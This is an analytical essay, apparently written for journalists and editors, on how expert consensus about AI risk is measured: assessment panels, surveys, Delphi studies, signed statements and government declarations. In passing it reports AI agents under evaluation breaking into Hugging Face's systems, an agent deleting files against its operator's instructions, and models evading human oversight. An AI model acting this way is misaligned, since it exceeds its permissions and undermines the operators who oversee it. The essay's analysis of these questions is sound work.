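The UK government has published principles and procedures for the project. According to its summary, Bengio and colleagues should present the debate objectively and acknowledge where experts disagree and why. Contributors should work towards a consensus, and if differences remain, the report can note dissenting views. Noting them is optional, whereas a National Academies member doesn't need the chair's permission to have a dissent printed.

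The 2024 interim report described disagreement in the main text. On loss of control, it said that experts disagreed about how plausible it was but broadly agreed that the general-purpose AI of the time lacked the capabilities to cause it. This usefully separated what was disputed from what was not. The 2025 edition sorted opinion on the likelihood of loss of control into three camps: people who thought it implausible, people who thought it likely, and people who thought it modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. It gave no numbers for the camps, so a reader could not tell whether they were similar in size or one included nearly everyone.

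The team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because AI was changing faster than annual reports could follow. The 2026 edition draws on new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, and the Forecasting Research Institute. Its scope is narrowed to "emerging risks", those that arise in the most capable systems. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. The lack of a section on bias in the 2026 edition does not mean that researchers have stopped considering it a real problem.

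### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus thematic briefs when they see a need. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep those disclosures current.

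The Secretary-General recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. According to a UN account of the meeting, the United States requested the vote and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the organization's mandate. Ukraine abstained over Russia's nominee, citing his reported links to a state-owned bank. The Inquirer reported that the United States also objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

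Governments voted on the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI but do not vote on its findings, which the panel's *FAQ* says are "not subject to UN review or approval".

The resolution contains no rule for settling disagreements between members. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text instead. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary of the negotiations, noted that the June 2025 draft already gave fewer details than previous versions. The UN panel has to write its own rules of procedure, whereas a meeting of all member governments decides the IPCC's. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members, the UK's representative urged them to agree on how to manage differences of opinion and to publish what they agreed.

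The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Between those dates it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The members describe the report as a basis for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that much of the outside scrutiny will come after publication, whereas IPCC reports receive most of theirs before.

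The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states that the content represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member has to endorse every point. It adds that members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". The same phrase appears in the 2024 edition of *Governing AI for Humanity*, in which the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed creating the panel and claimed a "majority consensus". The panel seems to have copied the disclaimer and changed "majority" to "broad", without defining either term.

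A reader therefore cannot tell a finding that 39 members support from one that 25 support. In Beatty and Moore's terms, the members have let the text stand as the group's position but have not reported how far they agree with it. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate who chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters at the launch that the panel had required a broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. If the members applied that filter strictly, their report probably understates what is known or suspected more often than it overstates it. But outsiders cannot check whether they did, because the panel has not explained how it recognized a consensus.

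In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel smoothed over its disagreements although its mandate is to document them. They want it to publish its threshold for consensus, describe how it handles minority positions, and set out competing views with the basis for each. Virginia Dignum supported creating the panel and served on the advisory body that proposed it.

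Their complaint is fair, but the panel did well to list, in a section on gaps in the evidence, areas where its members "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". These include effects on jobs and the extent of the risk that AI helps people outside governments misuse biology. A teacher could use the list to decide which claims to present as open. It shows where the panel as a whole was unsure, but not where some members were sure and others disagreed.

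The panel's silence on military AI has a different cause. The General Assembly limited the panel to the non-military domain, so its members did not assess autonomous weapons. They read the limit as also excluding military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. A programme about AI in warfare therefore can't cite the panel in support of either side.

### The four procedures compared

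| | IPCC | National Academies | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Elected bureau, from nominees of governments and observer organizations | The Academies | UK government chose the Chair, who leads the writers | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who controls the text? | Authors for the full report; governments and authors for the summary | Committee | Writers, with final responsibility on the Chair | Members |
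| Who reviews it? | Outside experts and governments | Outside experts, anonymous until publication | Specialists, national nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society | Wider consultation to follow the preliminary report |
| Do governments approve it? | Yes, the summary line by line | No | No | No |
| How does dissent appear? | In the report's account of the science; governments' objections on request | Signed dissent | In the text; dissenting views "can" appear | General disclaimer; no published rule |

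The last row matters more to a broadcaster or a teacher than the row on governments. The National Academies do without official approval and still let outsiders see who disagrees with what. Both AI bodies could adopt signed dissents without government permission.

### The proposal for an "IPCC for AI"

In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. Supporters of the UN panel have made a similar case. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls global technical consensus "a necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment to protect people from AI harms, and names the IPCC as the most famous precedent.

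A trusted scientific assessment is not a prerequisite for international agreement. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, before scientists had firmly established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. An assessment can still make agreement easier, and it would help anyone who has to decide whether a claim remains contested. It is harder to say whether the IPCC is the right model for producing one, and critics have raised four main difficulties.

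According to Oweke, an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and a cycle at its biodiversity counterpart takes three. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that trend continued through a six-year cycle, the length would double at least ten times, a thousandfold increase. Any statement about what current systems can do would then be badly out of date before delegates approved it.

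The responses so far have been to publish more often and in smaller pieces. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that working groups report twice a year and release preliminary drafts as soon as each group approved them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since shown that it can work quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released a brief about the breach on 21 September, according to its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel distinguished what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do in future.

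The panel released this brief quickly, but as an "advance unedited version". Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Given the WHO's mistake over airborne COVID-19, editors should be slower to drop an opposing view based on a brief than based on a full assessment.

The speed of AI development matters more for some claims than for others. A slow panel can establish that an agent broke a rule as well as a fast one can, because a verified case stays verified however quickly the technology changes. But claims about current models need frequent checking. An AI panel could therefore publish two kinds of document: slowly prepared, heavily reviewed reports on whether a harm exists and how it comes about, and frequent, short, dated briefs on what systems can currently do.

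Much of the evidence about AI models stays with their developers. Climate scientists, by contrast, get much of their data from public weather services and satellites, and rival teams can analyse the same records. The General Assembly asked the UN panel to assess existing research but gave it no power to demand unpublished results, and Bengio's team has no such power either. The quality of both groups' assessments is therefore limited by what companies have released.

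Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel criticizes developers for assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. They argue that the panel should explain how it accounts for where this evidence comes from, though they don't claim the evidence is wrong. Oweke adds that four of the panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology companies.

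Excluding the companies altogether would be a mistake, since they know things about their models that nobody else does. The United Nations University recommends drawing on private-sector knowledge in ways that avoid conflicts of interest, and the 1964 smoking committee did something similar with the cigarette manufacturers. But that committee also had plenty of research by people the industry did not employ. An AI panel that has only a developer's own tests should say that its finding rests on them. Dependence on companies seems the most serious of the four difficulties, because the panels cannot fix it by changing their own rules. Disclosure laws or outside testers with real access would help more.

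The IPCC's critics complain about government interference, but people who negotiated over the UN panel worried that it might have too little contact with governments. Developing countries wanted more say in nominations and a way for governments to guide the panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for influence and largely won. Oweke warns that complete isolation can make findings irrelevant to policymakers. He argued for one side in such negotiations, but the IPCC's history partly supports him, because governments find it hard to disown a summary they approved.

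Some influence on the panel remains even without approval. Tucker and colleagues observe that the panel has to report in time for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting whose schedule it does not control. The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and it has not published the amounts or conditions of their donations. This is not evidence that anyone has influenced a finding, but itemized accounts would make that suspicion easier to address.

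McNeil (2026) objects in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that how countries should build AI capacity and attract investment is a political question, as is what counts as an opportunity or a risk. He is right about these questions, and a panel that presented its answers to them as science would mislead people. His objection is much weaker against a finding that an AI agent deleted files after its operator told it not to. A panel can reduce the problem by separating its findings of fact from its policy choices and its judgements about how serious a risk is.

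How much government approval of a report helps someone meet a duty of balance depends on the rule they must follow. A summary approved by many governments would help a station under Ofcom's test, which is partly political, but would add little for a Wikipedia editor. Government approval is the most burdensome step in the IPCC's process, and it would be a mistake to copy it only to satisfy rules like Ofcom's, because a station can also rely on reports that no government has approved.

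The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel have overlapping membership. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the Safety Report and members of the UN panel. The UN also has a representative on the Safety Report's advisory panel. The UN panel cites the 2026 Safety Report and lists it twice in its references, under different numbers.

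Three people out of 40 could not impose a view on the rest, though a co-chair has more influence than an ordinary member. Tucker and colleagues ask why the UN panel gave so much space to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk. They observe that this focus matches the research of some of the panel's most prominent members, but say they don't doubt those members' integrity. A published account of how the panel chose its priorities would show whether the match is a coincidence.

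Some overlap makes sense because few people have both the expertise and the standing to lead such a project, and someone who sits on both bodies can help them divide the work. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the 2026 edition partly to complement the UN panel. IPCC authors also build on earlier assessments that some of them wrote.

The overlap affects how much weight an outsider should give to agreement between the two reports. An editor who finds the same statement in both should follow the references to the original studies and count those studies instead of the reports.

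## Surveys, Delphi studies and signed statements as measures of agreement

The two AI assessment bodies publish what their members broadly accept, but neither counts how many experts agree with each finding. A journalist who wants to write that "most AI researchers" believe something needs that count. So far, such counts have come from surveys, Delphi studies and lists of signatures.

A survey shows how opinion is spread across a defined group on a given date, if the people who answer resemble those who don't. A *Delphi study* is a survey in rounds, in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. It shows how much disagreement remains after this exchange. A signed statement shows only that its signatories accept its wording, because nobody knows how many others read it and declined to sign.

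### A Delphi study of 24 risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks, including fraud, job losses and systems that pursue unintended goals. The experts gave ratings and reasons in September 2025. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers, along with the anonymous reasons, and could change their own answers. They repeated this step in November, and 214 completed all three rounds.

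To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers emailed 826 people whom they found in their own database or whom participants nominated, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form, so nobody can calculate a response rate for the whole panel. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than experts in general. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

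The study defined consensus strictly. Experts used a five-point scale to rate how vulnerable various groups and industries were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. A rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median (the middle answer) and more than 60% were exactly on it. The table applies this rule to three invented panels of 100 experts, who rate how vulnerable AI users are to some risk.

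| | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Median | Within one point | On the median | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0 | 5 | 15 | 65 | 15 | 4 | 95% | 65% | Yes |
| Panel B | 0 | 5 | 22 | 50 | 23 | 4 | 95% | 50% | No |
| Panel C | 14 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 70 | 5 | 86% | 70% | No |

Panel B fails because its answers, though close together, do not settle on one rating. Panel C has the largest majority of the three but fails because 14 members think the opposite. Saeri and colleagues give the full rule in their methods section, but when they present their results on vulnerability they mention only the first half, which Panel B would pass.

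Real consensus was most common where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable". There, 81% of the ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% where the median was "moderately vulnerable". The experts agreed, for example, that AI users were extremely vulnerable to the centralization of power.

The rule covered vulnerability and responsibility but not severity, which is the source of the study's most quoted numbers. For severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the researchers averaged the results. They report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic harm.

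On average, the experts estimated that if governments and organizations took no further measures against AI risks, the chance of catastrophe by 2030 would be 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% from weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% from centralized power. The average estimate was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. In a scenario with "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, it stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24.

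These figures depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. The scale's examples included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and the global collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so an expert could give a high probability of "catastrophe" while expecting few deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. After a pilot, they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cost more than that every year. This left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", where a $50 billion loss would fall.

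They also warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line, and that they never estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe from any of the 24 risks. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* nevertheless reported that the experts saw "a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm from AI, as if they had made a single estimate. If anything, that figure is too low, because the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot be smaller than the chance of the most likely one, which the experts put at 21.5%.

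### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

The best-known numbers on AI and extinction come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results of its fourth survey and lists the earlier ones, which had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The project collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

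AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10% replied. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

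That 51% is about 760 people, fewer than 4% of those invited. Concluding that half of AI researchers think this way requires assuming that the other 90% would have answered much as the respondents did.

Grace defends that assumption in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, which mainly concerns the 2023 survey and its 15% response rate. She argues that this rate is normal for a large survey of specialists. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, AI Impacts paid participants, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence that campaigners did not produce the result is that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

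The check does not show how many people refused because they find the subject silly. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that around 10% of non-respondents might have avoided the survey because of their opinions, though she doubts the figure is that high. If it also applied to the latest survey, and all those people would have answered below 10%, the share of researchers giving at least 10% would fall from 51% to about 46%. Worried researchers would no longer be a majority, but there would still be many of them.

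The wording of a survey question can affect the results more than the choice of respondents. In the latest AI Impacts survey, respondents put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the survey asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same outcome, and the researchers say the reason for the 56-year gap is unclear.

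Answers about extinction were steadier. In 2023 all three versions of the question had a median of 5% or 10%, including one that asked only about the next hundred years. Grace takes this as a sign that the result is robust. It could also mean that respondents who have no way to calculate an answer pick a small round number whatever the time frame.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in an AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions didn't explain how extinction would happen and were unclear about what the AI could do and when. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. The survey does measure that, and it is good evidence against the claim that nobody in the field is worried. But van Erven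 is right that the question is too vague to show agreement on any particular claim, because two researchers who answer 10% may be imagining different disasters.

Researchers also seem to worry more about risks other than extinction. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. That survey is weaker evidence than the AI Impacts survey because its response rate was 4%, but the results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. The respondents also disagreed about policy. When asked what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic,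 34% chose a faster one and 34% a slower one.

### Forecasts before and after debate

An ordinary survey cannot show whether experts would still disagree after seeing the same evidence, because respondents don't see each other's arguments. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, came closer to testing this. Specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, discussed their forecasts for four months, with financial incentives to persuade each other.

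The AI specialists and superforecasters did little to change each other's estimates. At the end of the tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. This remaining gap is the best available evidence that the claim is contested in the strict sense. The tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a new one might produce different results.

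Its figures for 2030 are much lower than those of the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues quote estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% from forecasting tournaments, but those forecasters were considering a catastrophe that killed 800 million people, not one million. Comparing the figures without accounting for these definitions would exaggerate the gap between the two groups.

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. Many of its questions will have a definite answer within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of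 the public by 2037. Once the answers are known, readers can give more weight to whichever group has the better record. No group can build a record of predicting human extinction, but accuracy on software benchmarks may be a rough guide to a forecaster's judgement.

LEAP's experts disagree widely even on questions of this kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave it a 30% chance.

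LEAP asked experts what share of its panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid" scenario of AI progress, and the average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's report first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. A critic writing as titotal pointed out that the experts had forecast other people's opinions rather than AI progress itself, and the institute restored the original wording, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

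### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts surveys people who publish AI research. Most of them know how modern systems work, but many have barely thought about catastrophe. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts samples from. Saeri and colleagues surveyed specialists in AI risk, who know the arguments better but may have entered the field because they were already worried.

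An extreme case shows how much a survey's results can depend on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The question had changed slightly and two years had passed, but much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend.

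For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool, expects to be able to switch it off, and thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. The other expects advanced systems to behave like agents and develop drives such as self-preservation.

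The respondents who worried least also knew least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources or their own survival. Field suggests that better communication of such concepts would help. It may, but his correlation does not show that learning them makes people worry. People who already fear AI have more reason to read the literature, and a researcher may know the argument without knowing its name. The safety researchers, of whom there were only about ten in the sample, were somewhat less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts.

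Two of Field's results show how quoting a single percentage can mislead. He found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, since the figures add up to 120%. A campaigner on either side could accurately report only the result that suited them.

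None of these groups would be the right one to ask about a claim involving biological weapons. Machine-learning researchers can judge what information a model contains, but judging whether a novice could use that information takes laboratory experience.

### Why a shared average is not a consensus

A report that gives only the average of experts' estimates does not show whether they agree. The average is 10% when a hundred experts all say 10%, and also when fifty say 1% and fifty say 19%.

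Margins of error do not show how much experts disagree. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around their 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities, but this interval shows only how precisely they know the panel's average. Individual experts' estimates could range from near zero to 80% and still produce a narrow interval if the panel were large enough.

The figure of 10% has turned up so often that it is starting to look like a consensus. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Researchers then put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and *Large language models put existential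 risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) has the result in its title. These estimates do not all concern the same thing:

| Who gave about 10% | What they thought might happen | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Median respondent to AI Impacts' latest survey | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date |
| Delphi panel, for 18 of 24 separate risks (10% or more) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 2030 |
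| Hinton | The death of all humans | Within a decade |
| 241 language models | The same as in the AI Impacts question | No date |

The language models' agreement adds almost nothing to the survey, because developers train them on much of the same text, which probably includes news reports of AI Impacts' results. Human experts read those reports too. A researcher who has seen "10%" in headlines for years may give that answer because it seems normal, and it will then count as an independent judgement in the next survey.

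### What signatories agreed to

In 2023 hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures signed the one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, organized by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

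The signatories agreed that the risk is real enough to deserve high priority, but not on a probability, date, mechanism or remedy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.5% could sign the statement in good faith, as could someone who puts it at 50%, and a signatory might favour a ban on advanced AI or just more research funding. A broadcaster can cite the statement as evidence that prominent experts take the risk of extinction seriously, but not that they expect extinction or that the experts who did not sign disagree.

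The Singapore Consensus is a longer document that sets priorities for technical research on AI safety. Scientists, company researchers and officials met in Singapore in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on them. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed in 2026. The organizers drafted a text, circulated it and revised it over several rounds of comments, so contributors had more influence on the wording than people who sign a finished sentence. The 2025 text grouped the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 text added a fourth area, making society more resilient to the failures and misuse that do occur.

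The contributors endorsed a list of questions worth studying, and the document expressly leaves policy aside. The 2026 edition also makes some striking claims, including that a major biological attack with AI assistance may be possible within months or years. Reporting this claim as a consensus of 100 experts would be a mistake, because the agreement they sought was about research. People can agree that a danger needs study while disagreeing completely about how likely it is, and that disagreement is often the reason to study it.

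*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) considers a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Its unusual list of 22 authors includes Hinton and Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, as well as economists and philosophers.

Putting one's name to a paper normally means accepting its whole argument, which is a larger commitment than signing a one-sentence statement. But the title is phrased as a "what if", so readers cannot infer from the names that all 22 people expect an intelligence explosion or would give it the same odds. The list does show that senior people at competing companies, and some of their prominent critics, think the possibility deserves a serious answer. An editor could no longer reasonably treat it as a fringe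 topic, but would still need to present it as a possibility.

### Self-selection and commercial interest

Critics make two objections to signed statements. Signatories choose themselves, and some of them have money at stake.

Signatories select themselves, so a signed statement cannot show what share of experts hold a view, however many people sign it. A thousand names could be nearly everyone in a field or a small faction of it. But Hinton's and Bengio's signatures are enough to refute the claim that no serious scientist fears extinction from AI. For estimating proportions, a survey of a defined group is better even with a 10% response rate, because readers at least know how many people did not answer.

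The objection about money is stronger. Besides Altman, the company leaders who signed the 2023 statement included Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. A warning that a product could end the world also advertises the product's power, and it may encourage regulation that only large companies can afford.

One reply is to exclude everyone who works for an AI company and see who remains. The intelligence explosion paper has 22 authors, four of whom list a company affiliation. Without those four, it would still have Hinton, Bengio and 16 others. This is only a rough test, since academics can hold shares, consult for companies or depend on donors who care about AI risk.

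Some former employees of AI companies also dispute the claim that warnings about AI are marketing. Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" and that "this is not a marketing stunt". He also said that executives express more fear in private than to the press. Coxon is one witness, and he has his own cause to promote. Still, if the warnings were just advertising, employees would have little reason to keep making them after they quit.

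Commercial interest matters more for a signature than for an experiment. Other researchers can repeat an experiment whoever paid for it, but a signature records only the signatory's judgement, so a reader who doubts that judgement has nothing else to check. The same is true when a company's chief scientist signs a letter saying the risks are exaggerated.

### The proposal that NeurIPS should lead

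In the 2025 position paper *NeurIPS Should Lead Scientific Consensus on AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani argues that several bodies now generate and review evidence about AI, but none is responsible for forming a consensus. He wants NeurIPS to find out what AI researchers agree on in a more organized way, through pilot projects that borrow from the IPCC. He argues that even strong disagreement among researchers is no reason not to try, and he rejects the view that the conference should stay out of policy.

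NeurIPS has some advantages for running a survey. It already has a list of its authors, many of whom AI Impacts and Field had to track down by email, and researchers might be more willing to answer their own conference than an outside group known to be concerned about AI risk. But its members are experts on machine learning, so they could speak with authority on whether AI agents break rules in tests, and with much less authority on biological weapons or the effects of sexual deepfakes. AI companies also sponsor the conference and employ many of its attendees.

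A joint text also risks announcing agreement before the evidence is sufficient, a danger Miriam Solomon saw in medical consensus conferences. NeurIPS could avoid most of this risk by starting with a survey instead. It could ask its authors about a few precise claims, publish the full spread of answers and the response rate, and include an undisputed claim as a baseline, as Vickers and colleagues suggest.

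## How governments declare a risk to be real, and how they withdraw it

Surveys and expert panels show what scientists think about an AI risk. A government that announces the same risk may be relying on their work, taking a precaution or making a gesture to other governments. An editor has to find out which before citing the announcement as a reason to leave out an opposing view.

Governments declare a risk to be real in three main ways. In a *diplomatic declaration*, several states agree on a text that describes a danger, usually without taking on legal obligations. A government can also direct companies or agencies to look for a risk by naming it in a law or official guidance. Under some statutes, an official can make a *formal finding* that something is dangerous, and the government must then regulate it.

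| Act | Example | What it commits the state to | Must experts agree first? | How the state withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic declaration | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Talks and research that no court can enforce | No | It ignores the text or declines to sign the next one |
| Risk named in law or guidance | Systemic risks in the EU's AI rules | Under a law, supervising companies that must assess the risk | No | It amends the law or guidance |
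| Formal finding | US finding on greenhouse gases, 2009 | Setting emission standards | No, but the evidence must meet a legal test | It repeals the finding and defends its reasons in court |

### What governments signed at the AI summits

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, affirmed that the most capable AI models have the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They did so in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which New Zealand joined in October 2024.

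The Bletchley Declaration's wording is weaker than it sounds. "Potential" fits any probability above zero, and the declaration gives no date, mechanism or number of victims. The governments were worried partly because they knew so little. They wrote that the models' capabilities are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", and listed a shared scientific understanding of the risks among the things they still had to build. The US government had its scientists review the evidence on smoking before it adopted a position, but at Bletchley governments declared the risk and asked for the scientific review at the same meeting.

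The participants "resolve" to cooperate, to support research and to meet again. They also accept that national approaches may differ, and promise to act on the risks only "as appropriate". A government could later change its mind without breaking any law or having to explain itself.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministerial statement was more specific than the Bletchley text. The ministers said severe risks could come from models that meaningfully help groups outside government make chemical or biological weapons, and from models that evade human oversight. China attended but signed neither.

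In Paris in February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which China and about 60 others supported. Their reasons were very different. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and he warned against excessive regulation. The British government objected that the statement did not adequately address national security. The British refusal was not a denial that AI is dangerous, and neither country renounced the Bletchley Declaration.

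More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI and relied on voluntary measures, so the United States and Britain signing again is weak evidence of how they view catastrophic risk.

### Risks named in law and guidance

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose *general-purpose models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks, carry "systemic risk". Roughly, this means a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could do large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, specifies four such risks:

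- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model makes attacks or accidents with these materials easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables sophisticated or large-scale cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model distorts people's beliefs or behaviour in targeted ways and on a large scale.

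Companies that sign the Code promise to assess each of these risks for the models it covers and to decide whether the risk is acceptable. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties still apply to Meta.

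Companies must investigate the listed risks, but the list gives no probabilities. A company that assessed biological risk and found that its model gives novices no material help could still comply fully. The Code's definition of loss of control also includes cases in which people could later regain control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose UN mandate is to assess research, not make rules, used a similarly broad definition in its September brief. A broadcaster who cites the Code or the brief should not imply that either one endorses a forecast of catastrophe.

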